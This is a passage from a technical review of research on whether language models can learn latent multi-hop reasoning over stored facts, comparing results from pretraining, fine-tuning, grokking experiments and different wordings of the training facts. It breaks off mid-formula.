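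In Karmim and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning failed to teach latent two-hop reasoning that worked on held-out people, and so did pretraining in which 70% of the text was compositional. If the skill must carry over to new people, their result is therefore not a case where pretraining taught it and fine-tuning could not. The result also counts against a simple reading of Allen-Zhu's advice, that developers need only mix reasoning examples into pretraining early enough.

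This also contrasts with the parity experiments, where fine-tuning did carry over to new people. The parity training questions covered all twelve months, so the last step was always familiar. With the birthday questions, the model has never used a fact about a held-out friend as the last step of anything.

A better test of exposed people would hold back some of the combinations. The training text might say where Marcus's friend was born but never what Marcus's friend studied, even though the friend's major appears in other compositional examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, ran this kind of test with abstract symbols in place of people. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all the individual facts and some of the two-hop combinations. Some of the withheld combinations joined two facts that both appeared in other compositional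 examples.

The model first memorised its training examples. After much longer training, it answered these withheld questions perfectly. It had never read the answers, so it must have combined the facts. This is far better evidence that training from scratch can produce latent two-hop reasoning than the 83% is.

But when the second fact of a question had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training ran. When only the first fact had appeared that way, accuracy rose late in training, though only partially. For Marcus, this suggests that a model might answer questions about a new person whose friend had already appeared in compositional examples. Karmim and colleagues couldn't observe this, because nobody in their held-out half has a friend in the exposed half.

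The failure on held-out people matches the result in a cleaner setting, but it need not be permanent. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) closed the gap for held-out facts by presenting the single facts differently.

### Withholding pairs instead of people

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, report a more encouraging result about facts that never appear in reasoning examples. They study how to divide a fixed amount of pretraining between single facts and examples that combine them. In their main test with sentences, they invented 32 people and 32 relations, such as "assessor" and "trainer". Every person has one of each, which makes 1,024 facts. To answer a typical question, the model must name the trainer of a given person's assessor.

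They trained a 12-million-parameter model from scratch for 300 steps, or about 10 million tokens. The text mixed statements of single facts with 3,000 worked examples of two, three or four hops. They left some person–relation pairs out of the worked examples but kept them among the single facts, then tested the model on questions that needed at least one of those pairs. In every setting, some mixture of facts and worked examples did better than either alone.

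Withholding a pair is a much milder test than withholding a person. If the worked examples never use the identity of Nevaeh's assessor, they can still use Nevaeh's trainer and other people's assessors, so the model practices using Nevaeh as a step in a chain and "assessor" as a relation. Even when Huang and colleagues barred 70% of the pairs, each person kept about ten of their 32 pairs on average, whereas a held-out person in the friend and enemy experiments keeps none. *DiscoLoop* (2026) also uses the stricter test, with a separate set of entities whose facts appear only individually.

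The bigger difference is that Huang and colleagues' model writes out its steps. Each worked example states that Nevaeh's assessor is Jesse, then that Jesse's trainer is Delaney, and then gives the answer. With this chain of thought, each step needs only one fact. Zhang and colleagues also withheld individual facts rather than whole entities, but their model had to answer immediately, and it failed whenever the second step needed a withheld fact. Huang and colleagues' success is therefore more likely due to writing out the steps than to the milder form of withholding.

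The test's design also partly explains why mixtures do better. A model trained only on worked examples can't know the barred facts because it has never read them, and a model trained only on single facts has never seen a question. A more useful finding is that the best mixture for four-hop questions had a larger share of single facts than the best mixtures for two-hop and three-hop questions. Barring more pairs lowered the highest accuracy that any mixture reached.

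Huang and colleagues derive a similar pattern mathematically for a simplified transformer. Let L be the number of steps in each reasoning example and q the share of facts barred from them, and set z = L(1 − q). The best weight on single facts is then approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)).

With two steps and half the facts barred, z is 1 and the weight is 0.5. With four steps, z is 2 and the weight rises to about 0.58. Longer examples give more practice at combining facts, but they take up more of the training budget, so the model needs more single-fact text to cover everything else. The formula applies to steps the model writes out and can't be used to work out how much compositional text latent reasoning needs.

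They also pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of mathematics, mixing general web pages with worked solutions. They then measured its loss on solutions to school mathematics problems, where a lower loss means better prediction. The loss was 1.785 with web pages alone, 1.608 with 20% worked solutions, and 7.513 with worked solutions alone. In the last case, the model trained on the same 277 million tokens about 36 times and overfitted.

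A further experiment varied when the worked solutions were introduced, a comparison the parity experiments lack. Every run lasted 10,000 steps, and worked solutions made up 20% of the tokens. The loss was 1.744 when the solutions were included from the start, 1.771 when they began after 4,000 steps, 1.853 after 6,000 and 2.411 after 8,000.

Adding the solutions later gave worse results, but waiting until 40% of the way through training made very little difference. The sharp rise at the end may also have another cause. To fit the same number of solutions into the last 2,000 steps, Huang and colleagues had to leave out all web pages, and their earlier results show that training on solutions alone does harm. The experiment concerns written mathematics, so it is weak evidence on whether latent reasoning over stored facts must start early.

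### Arithmetic tables as stored knowledge

Allen-Zhu's Mano task, which chains arithmetic operations modulo 23, is stronger evidence that a model can learn in pretraining to operate on what it has stored. The addition, subtraction and multiplication tables have 23 × 23 entries each, or 1,587 facts in all. A problem with three operations might be (5 × 7) + (3 − 9), which equals 29, or 6 modulo 23. The model has to give the 6 immediately, although it needs the product and the difference before it can add them.

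Allen-Zhu trained models on problems with up to 10, 13 or 16 operations and tested them on the longest. Memorised answers cannot explain success on these problems, because even one with 10 operations contains 11 numbers, which gives almost a quadrillion combinations before counting the choice of operations. The model has to look up entries in its tables and use the results in further look-ups. The friend and enemy experiments failed to establish that models do this for exposed people.

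The training text contains problems of every length, starting at one operation, which Allen-Zhu considers essential. A one-operation problem states a single table entry, and models learn short problems before longer ones. This progression may matter as much as the early start. In the friend and enemy experiments, the training text went no further than two hops, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near chance.

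A model's performance also depends on its design and on luck. Allen-Zhu added a small component that mixes each token's internal state with those of the three tokens before it. With it, a Llama-style model did as well on problems of up to 13 operations as the standard version did on problems of up to 10. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, even though Allen-Zhu reported the best of eight runs for each. All models had the same limited training, so a low score may mean only that a model learns slowly.

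When introducing the Mano task, Allen-Zhu writes that answering "What is [name]'s sister's birthdate?" likewise requires pretraining or continued pretraining, because fine-tuning alone cannot reliably teach it. Mano doesn't test that claim, because it has no held-out facts and no version in which the model sees the longer problems only after pretraining.

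## The view that fine-tuned facts can use a skill from pretraining

Allen-Zhu, Karmim and their colleagues trained small models on little besides invented biographies, so those models could not learn from ordinary text how facts combine. Balesni and colleagues instead fine-tuned new facts into models that were already trained, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Their results suggest that pretraining teaches some latent two-hop reasoning, and that a model can sometimes apply it to a fact it learns later.

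The first version of their paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (November 2024), was more pessimistic. Its subtitle stated that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. A month later, *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) described models that combined a newly learned fact with one they had learned earlier. Balesni and colleagues then tried a similar experiment on many more kinds of fact, added it to their paper and changed the title. They still report the original failure in the revised version, but conclude that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning".

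### Two invented facts

The first experiment used 693 invented couples, such as Russ and Hay. Hay was born in a city called Showing. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on data that included a two-hop question about each of 450 couples, answered both with a chain of thought and with only the name of the city. They worded every question and answer in 30 ways, so the models trained on 13,500 direct answers to two-hop questions. They then tested the models on the other 243 couples.

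All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they could write the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers could also check the probabilities for Llama and Qwen, and the right city was hardly more probable than a city taken from another question.

The direct two-hop examples had no visible effect. Llama's direct answers stayed at chance when it was trained without the chain-of-thought examples, and also when it was trained without any two-hop examples. Its chain-of-thought answers did get much worse without chain-of-thought examples. Two attempts to force the network to connect the facts internally also failed.

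The 13,500 examples cover only 450 couples, so they are less varied than their number suggests. In Allen-Zhu and Li's parity experiments, the variety of people in the training group mattered more than the number of times the model saw each question. Each spouse also appeared in only two single facts and at most one two-hop question, so memorising the answers may have been easier than learning a method. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their result shows that this amount of fine-tuning did not teach the skill, and that if the models already had it from pretraining, they could not apply it to two new facts at once.

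### Facts that share a document or a prompt

The models did better when they learned the two facts together. Balesni and colleagues repeated the experiment, except that every training document naming Hay as Russ's spouse then gave Hay's birthplace. Llama could then answer some two-hop questions directly, even about couples whose two-hop question was not in its training data.

The model may do this without reasoning in two steps. "Russ" is still in the context when the model predicts "Showing", so training can link Russ to Showing directly, and the model can later answer in one hop. When the facts are in separate documents, Russ and Showing never occur together, so training can't link them this way. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

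The same shortcut did not appear in the friend and enemy experiments, even though "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" puts Marcus and Ashford in the same sentence. A likely reason is that those models could also learn Delia's birthplace from her own biography, so linking it to Marcus helped little. By contrast, the documents that taught Llama Hay's birthplace all mentioned Russ too.

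Balesni and colleagues also put other text between the two facts. Sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered the accuracy, and facts about ten other couples lowered it to chance, although the model still gave the right answers more probability than shuffled ones. This is only weak evidence of two hops, because a model that had just learned which eleven cities shared a document with Russ would give those cities more probability than all the others, and so would also give the right answers more probability than shuffled ones.

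In a separate test without fine-tuning, the prompt contained the facts, with the couple in question mixed in among ten others. Llama again answered some two-hop questions directly. A memorised link between Russ and Showing can't explain this, but the model did not need to recall either fact from its weights.

### One new fact and one old one

The main evidence for this view comes from an experiment that pairs an invented fact with a natural one, a fact about the real world that the model learned in pretraining. For example, fine-tuning taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. The natural fact is that Martin Odersky created Scala. The model then had to name the creator of Nadia's favourite language without writing out any intermediate steps.

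Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets of this type, each with about 20 invented facts and its own kind of bridge entity, such as a programming language or a country. They trained separate models on each dataset and asked 63 kinds of two-hop question. The training data contained only the individual invented facts, with no two-hop examples. No text connects Nadia with Odersky, so the answer can't have appeared in the model's training data.

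On average, the models recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the natural facts about 65% of the time. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

A model can combine two facts only if it knows both. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, the models knew both for 0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64% of the questions. They answered 20% correctly, so they combined the facts in 0.20 / 0.64 ≈ 31% of the cases where they knew both.

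This estimate applies the averages to every kind of question, but accuracy varied greatly with the types of bridge entity and answer, so a model may combine facts easily in some areas and hardly ever in others. The estimate also counts lucky guesses as successes. Guessing can't explain all the successes, though, because the models assigned clearly higher probability to the right answers than to the same answers shuffled.

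*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) repeated the test with 1,380 two-hop questions and got slightly lower scores. Llama 3 8B answered 17% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 11%. When the question named the real bridge entity, so the models needed only the natural fact, they answered 67% and 66% correctly. By the same arithmetic (17/67 and 11/66), Llama combined the facts in about a quarter of the possible cases and Qwen in about a sixth.

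Shi also compared new facts with old ones in the same position. Qwen could directly answer 54% of a set of two-hop questions about real people, such as who is the head of state of a person's country. Shi then used fine-tuning to change the first fact, such as the person's country. Qwen could state the new fact, but it answered only 30% of the questions that depended on it. Some of this drop may come from competition with the old fact, which is still in the weights, whereas Nadia had no earlier favourite language to compete with Scala.

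Changing how fine-tuning stores the first fact more than made up for the loss, raising Qwen's score on these questions from 30% to 71%. Shi added a term to the training objective that makes the model's internal state after a phrase like "the country of citizenship of [person]" resemble its state after reading the new country's name, but the training still contained no two-hop questions. On the questions about invented people, accuracy rose from 17% to 49% in Llama and from 11% to 41% in Qwen. These gains strongly support the view that pretraining supplies the skill, because nothing in the added training shows the model how to get from a programming language to its creator. The model must already have been able to take that step.

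### Extractive structures

Feng and colleagues propose an explanation for how a model can combine a fine-tuned fact with what it already knows. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the model is then asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. In their explanation, three groups of components each do part of the computation, where a component is one attention head or one feed-forward network at a particular layer and token.

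Fine-tuning stores the new link from John Doe to Tokyo in the weights of the informative components. Upstream components process the prompt so that the name "John Doe" reaches the informative components in a form that activates the link. Downstream components then turn Tokyo into "Japanese". Only the informative components need to change much during fine-tuning, because the model already has the upstream and downstream components from pretraining.

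To find the three groups, Feng and colleagues swap parts between the original model and the fine-tuned one. Let R measure how well the original model does on the two-hop question, for example by the log-probability of the right answer. Let W be the original weights of a component and W′ its fine-tuned weights. The informative score is

R[W ← W′] − R,

which is the improvement from giving the original model the fine-tuned weights of that one component. For the downstream score, the component keeps its original weights but receives the input z′ that it would get in the fine-tuned model. If f(z′, W) is the output it then produces and y is its usual output, the score is

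R[y ← f(z′, W)] − R.

The upstream score measures how much R falls when a constant replaces the component's output. Feng and colleagues measure this fall with fine-tuned weights in the later layers, then subtract the fall measured with the original weights there. A large difference means the newly stored fact depends on that component. Testing every component separately would take too many runs, so they use a linear approximation of each score.

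They applied this to OLMo 7B, an open model, with 20 real cities and 20 invented names. The new fact was the first hop in half of the tests, as with John Doe's language, and the second hop in the other half. For example, the model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensō-ji temple.

According to the scores, a new first fact was mostly in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name, while a new second fact was mostly in the late layers, at the last token before the answer. To check this, Feng and colleagues either restored some layers to their original weights after fine-tuning or froze them beforehand. The table gives results from an early draft, *How do language models generalize to implications of facts they are trained on?*. Each number is the average number of wrong answers the model ranked above the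 right one, so 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 9.5. "Early" means the first two thirds of the layers, and "late" means the last third.

| Layers without new weights | New first fact: recall | New first fact: two-hop | New second fact: recall | New second fact: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Early, restored afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Late, restored afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
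| Early, frozen beforehand | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Late, frozen beforehand | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

When the early layers were frozen before fine-tuning, the model still learned perfectly where John Doe lives, but it had to store the fact in the late layers and could make little use of it to work out what language he speaks. With the late layers frozen instead, the model learned who the mayor of Tokyo is but could rarely name him when asked for the mayor of the city where the temple is. A model can therefore recall a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it in one of the two steps.

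A later study, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, also found that a model retrieves fine-tuned facts in two places, at the tokens that name the entity and at the final token before the answer. Either place was enough for some facts, while others needed both.

The ranks somewhat overstate the model's ability. Ranking the right language first on a short list is easier than producing it unprompted, and the link between a major city and its language is among those a model learns best. Balesni and colleagues say that results from a single type of entity call for caution, and their average of 20% over 63 kinds of question is a better guide to how often the skill works.

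### How pretraining could build the components

Feng and colleagues propose that the extractive components form when a model trains on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned that Ann lives in Tokyo and then trains on a text in which she speaks Japanese to her neighbours. Fetching "Tokyo" from its weights helps it predict "Japanese", so training strengthens the components that do the fetching. The model can then use those components for anyone else who lives in Tokyo. If it trains on the text about Ann's Japanese before it has learned where she lives, it has nothing to fetch and can only memorise the sentence.

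Feng and colleagues made up two relations to test whether the order matters. "Dax" connects a person with a city, and "wug" connects a person with an animal. Every city had its own animal, so everyone who daxes Tokyo also wugs the tiger. They took a version of OLMo from just before the last phase of its pretraining and trained it on the cities and animals of 80 people. Then they taught it the cities of 20 new people and tested it on those people's animals.

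The model could work out the new animals if it had learned the 80 people's cities before their animals, or both mixed together, but not if it had learned all the animals first. It learned all the training statements whatever the order, so poor recall did not cause the failure.

A second test moved the new skill from one copy of the model to another. Let W(F) be the weights after the model has learned the 80 people's cities, and W(F, I) the weights after it has also learned their animals. The difference should contain whatever the model uses to get from a person's city to an animal. Feng and colleagues trained another copy on different cities for the same people, which gave weights W(F′), and added the difference:

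W(graft) = W(F′) + W(F, I) − W(F).

The second copy had not been trained on any animals, but the average rank of the animals that matched its own cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The average rank of the first copy's animals also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the transferred change carried some memorised answers too. For comparison, another transfer used the change from training on the animals without the cities. The copy that received it gave the first copy's animals an average rank of 0.43 and its own animals 8.38, which is little better than guessing.

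Feng and colleagues meant this training to imitate pretraining. But it was very short and came after nearly all of the model's real pretraining, so the result is also evidence that later training can teach a new second step. The model learned to get from a city to an animal by training on 80 people, and it applied this to 20 others. Allen-Zhu and Li's luckiness questions had the same structure.

In both experiments, the bridge entities had appeared in training examples that required the second step. Hay and the friends of held-out people in the friend and enemy experiments had not appeared in such examples, and the models failed in those cases.

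### What pretraining has to supply

Pretraining may therefore give a model something narrower than a general ability to combine any two facts. Ordinary text often refers to a programming language indirectly and then names its creator, so the model may have learned to use "Odersky created Scala" as a second hop long before it was trained on any facts about Nadia. It had no such training with Hay's birthplace. On this view, Llama succeeded with Scala because pretraining had taught it to use that particular fact as a second hop.

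Zhang and colleagues' experiments with abstract symbols fit this explanation well. Their transformer always failed when a question's second fact had appeared in training only on its own. The second facts in the questions about Russ and Hay had appeared only that way, but those in the questions about Nadia had not if the model already used them in two-step reasoning during pretraining.

However, the explanation does not account for the results on mayors. The fact that John Doe is mayor of Tokyo was new, and no text had used it as a second hop, yet OLMo ranked him far above chance. But the model had already learned a lot about Tokyo. Perhaps two-step reasoning requires a familiar bridge entity but can use a new fact about it.

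Results from small models also support this view. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added a task to the training data in which the model receives the name of a bridge entity and must return it. Transformers trained this way could combine facts that they had learned separately. Pretraining may have the same effect for "Tokyo", which appears many times in the data, both as an answer and as the subject of other facts. By contrast, "Hay" had appeared as a person's name in only two facts.

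Models can build on some facts more easily than others, even among facts they know well. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models had learned in pretraining, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. For example, Europe might be "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some places and their animals without mentioning continents, then asked about other places. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich, since both are in Europe.

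Before the fine-tuning, they measured how well a simple linear classifier could read the continent from the model's internal state at the place name. They did the same for 70 relations in 11 models. Within each model, this measure predicted how well the new labels carried over to held-out subjects, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. They were still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. So how pretraining stored a fact affects what later training can do with it, and good recall of the fact doesn't guarantee that later training can use it.

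It is less clear that the models took two hops. They may have learned to go straight from some feature of their internal state for Munich to "crab", without recalling "Europe". Their mistakes suggest this, because when a model gave the wrong animal, the continent paired with that animal was more often among the classifier's top choices than among the model's own answers to the question about continents. Such a one-step route might also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned luckiness values much more easily than remainders.

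### Wording that makes a new fact usable

The wording of new facts can make a large difference. For *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and Wu invented 20 countries, each with a capital city famous for an animal. For instance, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They wrote the facts in two styles and fine-tuned models on one or the other.

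The first style states each fact plainly in about ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The second refers to the answer indirectly. One passage assigns a colour to each of four cities, including green to Copperton, and ends with the statement that the capital of Andoria has the colour green. Other passages are multiple-choice questions that end with a letter instead of a name. The colours, letters and other cities vary between passages.

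Then, after five worked examples, the models had to directly name the animal that the capital of Andoria is famous for. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Plain statements | Indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (LoRA) | 35.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.2 | 81.2 |

Recall can't explain the difference, because all the models answered at least 95% of the one-hop questions. A shared document can't explain it either, because capitals and animals appear in separate passages of the training text. This result conflicts with Balesni and colleagues' conclusion that one of the two facts must come from pretraining.

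Some of the disagreement may come from Zhang, Li and Wu's easier task. Even with plain statements, their models scored far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 animals, whereas models in the couples experiment stayed at chance. Zhang, Li and Wu used only 20 chains of facts, their final answers were real animals, and they trained for up to 20 passes with settings they had chosen for good results on a related task. Balesni and colleagues made a single pass over their data. They report that differences in learning rate, number of passes and rewording did not explain why their models succeeded with natural facts and failed with invented ones, but they did not try indirect references.

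Zhang, Li and Wu explain their result by saying that plain statements teach the model which words occur together, while indirect references teach it the fact itself. As evidence, they report that a model trained on plain statements gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

The indirect text differs in that it gives the model practice in recalling a fact and using it immediately. To predict "green", the model has to work out that the capital is Copperton, without writing it, and then find Copperton's colour in the passage. In the friend and enemy experiments, text that omitted the friend's name gave the models similar practice, but it also revealed the answers to the test questions. The passages about colours don't, because none of the test questions are about colours.

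The indirect style also helped with real facts that Wikipedia had added recently. Llama 3 8B answered 27.4% of the multi-hop questions about them before fine-tuning, 61.3% after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on indirect references. For the 70B model, the figures were 49.7%, 77.9% and 85.7%.

Such averages can hide failures, because they mix questions that end with the new fact and questions that only pass through it. Shi separated the two in a related set of questions. After plain fine-tuning, models answered between 81% and 89% of the questions that ended with the new fact, but only about 30% of those that used it as the first hop. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because each model learned one new fact at a time and could do well by repeating the new answer whenever the question was roughly on the topic.

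Zhang, Li and Wu got part of the benefit from plain statements. They fine-tuned a model, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their original weights, and fine-tuned it again on the same text. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the questions about animals rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. This agrees with the finding that a new first fact is most useful in the lower layers. But training only the lower third from the start gave 40.5%, so storing a fact in the lower layers is not enough.

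Later work has confirmed that the form of the training text matters. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that models generalise better from new facts in question-and-answer form than from the same kind of information in documents or articles. But the models still had trouble using those facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples. The couples in the experiment with Russ and Hay were already in question-and-answer form, which didn't help either. Rewriting those couples as indirect references and changing nothing else would show whether the high scores on capitals and animals come from the wording or from the easier task.

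## The view that the form of the facts matters more than the stage

Zhang, Li and Wu's indirect references helped models combine new facts without any two-hop examples, so the way training presents a fact can matter a great deal. Besides wording, facts can differ in how often they appear in two-hop examples and whether they appear as the first hop or the second. Most of the evidence on these points comes from small transformers trained from scratch on symbols, because this lets researchers control every example.

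### Grokking and the example ratio

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* tests two-hop questions as well as comparison questions. Wang, Yue and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 facts, for 40,000 single facts in total. Each fact links one entity to another, as in "Ann, brother, Ben". They set aside 5% of the facts and joined pairs of the others into two-hop examples, such as "Ann, brother, birth city, Leeds". They then trained an eight-layer transformer on many of these examples and on all the single facts, including the 5% they had set aside.

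After about 14,000 steps, the model had memorised over 99% of its training examples. Up to that point, it had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly, even when both facts had appeared in other two-hop examples. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these questions rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

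Grokking didn't help with the held-out facts. The model could recall each of them, but its accuracy on questions that joined two of them was still zero after 2 million steps.

For the other facts, the speed of grokking depended on the example ratio φ, the number of two-hop training examples divided by the number of single facts they draw on. The main run had a ratio of 7.2. With a ratio of 18, the model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished memorising, so the delay had almost vanished. Enlarging the dataset at the same ratio made no important difference. This contradicts earlier explanations that grokking begins once the training set reaches a certain size.

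A ratio of 18 is extreme, however. Each entity has 20 facts, about 19 of them not held out, so the data allow only about 19 two-hop questions per fact. At a ratio of 18, the model had trained on about 95% of these questions.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by counting what the network has to store. With N single facts and a ratio of φ, memorising every fact and every two-hop answer takes N(1 + φ) entries, or 8.2N at a ratio of 7.2. A network that takes two hops needs at most 2N, because it stores every fact in its lower layers and a second copy in its upper layers of each fact that it uses as a second hop. In the long run, training favours the solution that stores less, especially with weight decay, a common setting that keeps pushing weights towards zero. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay sped up grokking.

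By the same count, two-hop reasoning seems to have offered little or no saving over memorising in two earlier experiments. Balesni and colleagues trained on 450 couples, with two facts and one two-hop question per couple, so the ratio of questions to facts was 0.5. Memorising takes 900 + 450 = 1,350 entries, and so does answering in two hops, because the upper layers need their own copies of the 450 birthplaces. In the friend and enemy experiments, each exposed person had eight facts and 16 two-hop questions, a ratio of 2. Answering in two hops would save a third of the entries, compared with three quarters in Wang and colleagues' main run. The count is only a rough guide, since the experiments also differed in training length and in what the models had already learned.

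### The second hop must be familiar

Accuracy on held-out facts stayed at zero at every ratio, so the ratio can't explain the failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that nothing in training pushes the upper layers to store a fact that is never used as a second hop. If they are right, a held-out fact might still work as a first hop.

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with similar data and a network of the same size. Suppose "Ann's brother is Ben" is a held-out fact, but other two-hop examples use Ben's birthplace as the second hop. The model eventually learned to answer such questions, though later than questions in which neither fact was held out. It never learned to answer them when Ben's birthplace was the held-out fact. Zhang and colleagues later found the same difference in the experiments with abstract symbols described earlier.

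Ye and colleagues found that the model could use a fact as the second hop of a new question only if training had used that fact as a second hop. They let certain facts appear in two-hop examples as the first hop but never as the second. For instance, the training data might include a question about the river that runs through Ben's birth city, which uses Ben's birthplace as the first hop, but never one about the birth city of someone whose brother is Ben, which uses it as the second. The model failed whenever a question needed one of these facts as its second hop, and did as well as before on all the others. The more often training had used a fact as a second hop, the earlier the model could answer new questions that ended with it.

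A network of this kind seems to learn a fact separately for each role the fact plays. In one run, Ye and colleagues trained a model only on two-hop examples, with no single facts. It still learned to answer new combinations, but much more slowly. For example, the training data never stated that Ben was born in Leeds, but it included enough two-hop examples ending in Leeds for the model to use that fact as a second hop. Stating a fact on its own, as most fine-tuning experiments do, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to use it as a second hop.

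The success with an unfamiliar first hop is also fragile. It appeared when 20% of the facts were held out, but not when 50% or 70% were. It also disappeared when the held-out facts were the only ones the training data stated singly. Ye and colleagues regard the success as a side effect of the order in which a transformer reads. After "Ann, brother", the network is in the same internal state whether the line ends there or goes on to "birth city", so training on the single fact also trains the first half of the two-hop question. Training on single facts doesn't help with the second half in this way, because "Ben, birth city" is a very different input from "Ann, brother, birth city".

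### Real facts and the limits of the ratio

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce grokking with facts from Wikipedia. They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a public dataset of questions that each need several facts. The dataset has only about one question for every two single facts, a ratio of 0.5, but they estimate that slow grokking needs a ratio of at least about 3.6.

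That minimum is hard to reach with real facts. Abramov and colleagues show that, in a large random network of facts, the ratio for two-hop questions can't exceed the average number of facts per entity. Wang and colleagues' entities had 20 facts each, but many people and places in a real collection have only one or two. So Abramov and colleagues used a language model to write more. For comparison questions, such as whether the Louvre and a park in Avignon are in the same country, they expanded 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. For two-hop and three-hop questions, they expanded 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, a ratio of 6.25. The method worked even though some of the added facts were false.

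They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. With the extra data, its accuracy on comparisons between held-out facts rose from 59% to 96%. Guessing would get about half right. On questions that chain facts together, it answered 93% of new combinations correctly when the facts had appeared in other such questions. With held-out facts, it answered 7% correctly, up from 3% without the extra data.

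The contrast between comparing and chaining matches what Wang and colleagues found with symbols. A network can compare the locations of two places by looking up both at once in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. To find the birth city of Ann's brother, it needs the fact about his birth city in a higher layer than the fact about who he is. Raising the ratio therefore leads a model to combine facts instead of memorising answers, but it doesn't let the model use a fact in a role it has never had.

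The task was even harder when the facts came in Wikipedia-style paragraphs instead of short triples such as "Paris, country, France". The extra data then brought only modest gains on held-out facts, even for comparisons.

### Longer chains need many more examples

The number of possible questions grows rapidly with the number of hops. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions a model needs for two, three and four hops. They invented 500 people in five tiers of 100 and linked each person to people in the next tier through 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". Each question starts with one of the 100 people in the bottom tier and follows one of the 20 relations at each hop, so there are 100 × 20² = 40,000 possible two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions.

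Yao and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on a short profile of every person and a random sample of the questions. They tested it on other questions about the same people, so it had to combine familiar facts in new ways. They ran the experiment both from random weights and from the original GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would get about 1% right.

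| Hops | Training questions | GPT-2 from scratch | Pretrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by about ten. The increase from two hops to three is less certain than the one from three to four, because Yao and colleagues never tried fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions. On a smaller dataset, with ten relations instead of 20, the number grew more slowly, from 4,000 questions for two hops to 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four.

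The model needs so many questions because of the number of combinations of relations, not the number of facts in the chain. Yao and colleagues showed this by restricting the first two hops of the four-hop questions to a single relation each. The model still had to chain four facts but needed only 20,000 questions instead of 2 million.

Even the two-hop result relied on many training questions per fact. The 20,000 questions use 2,000 facts as first hops and another 2,000 as second hops, so each fact appears in about ten questions, compared with at most one in the couples experiment.

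The order of training made a large difference. When the model practised two-hop questions first, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones, it reached perfect accuracy with 32,000 two-hop, 100,000 three-hop and 100,000 four-hop questions. That total is about a ninth of the original 2 million. Mixing all the lengths from the beginning helped only a little. This fits poorly with Allen-Zhu's arithmetic experiment, where models learned from a mixture of short and long problems. Perhaps a mixture is enough when every problem uses the same small tables, as in arithmetic.

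Longer chains also need deeper networks. On the smaller dataset, a network with two layers got 31% of two-hop questions right and one with three layers got 96%, while four-hop questions took five layers to reach 95%. Yao and colleagues prove a related lower bound on the number of layers L for a chain of k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

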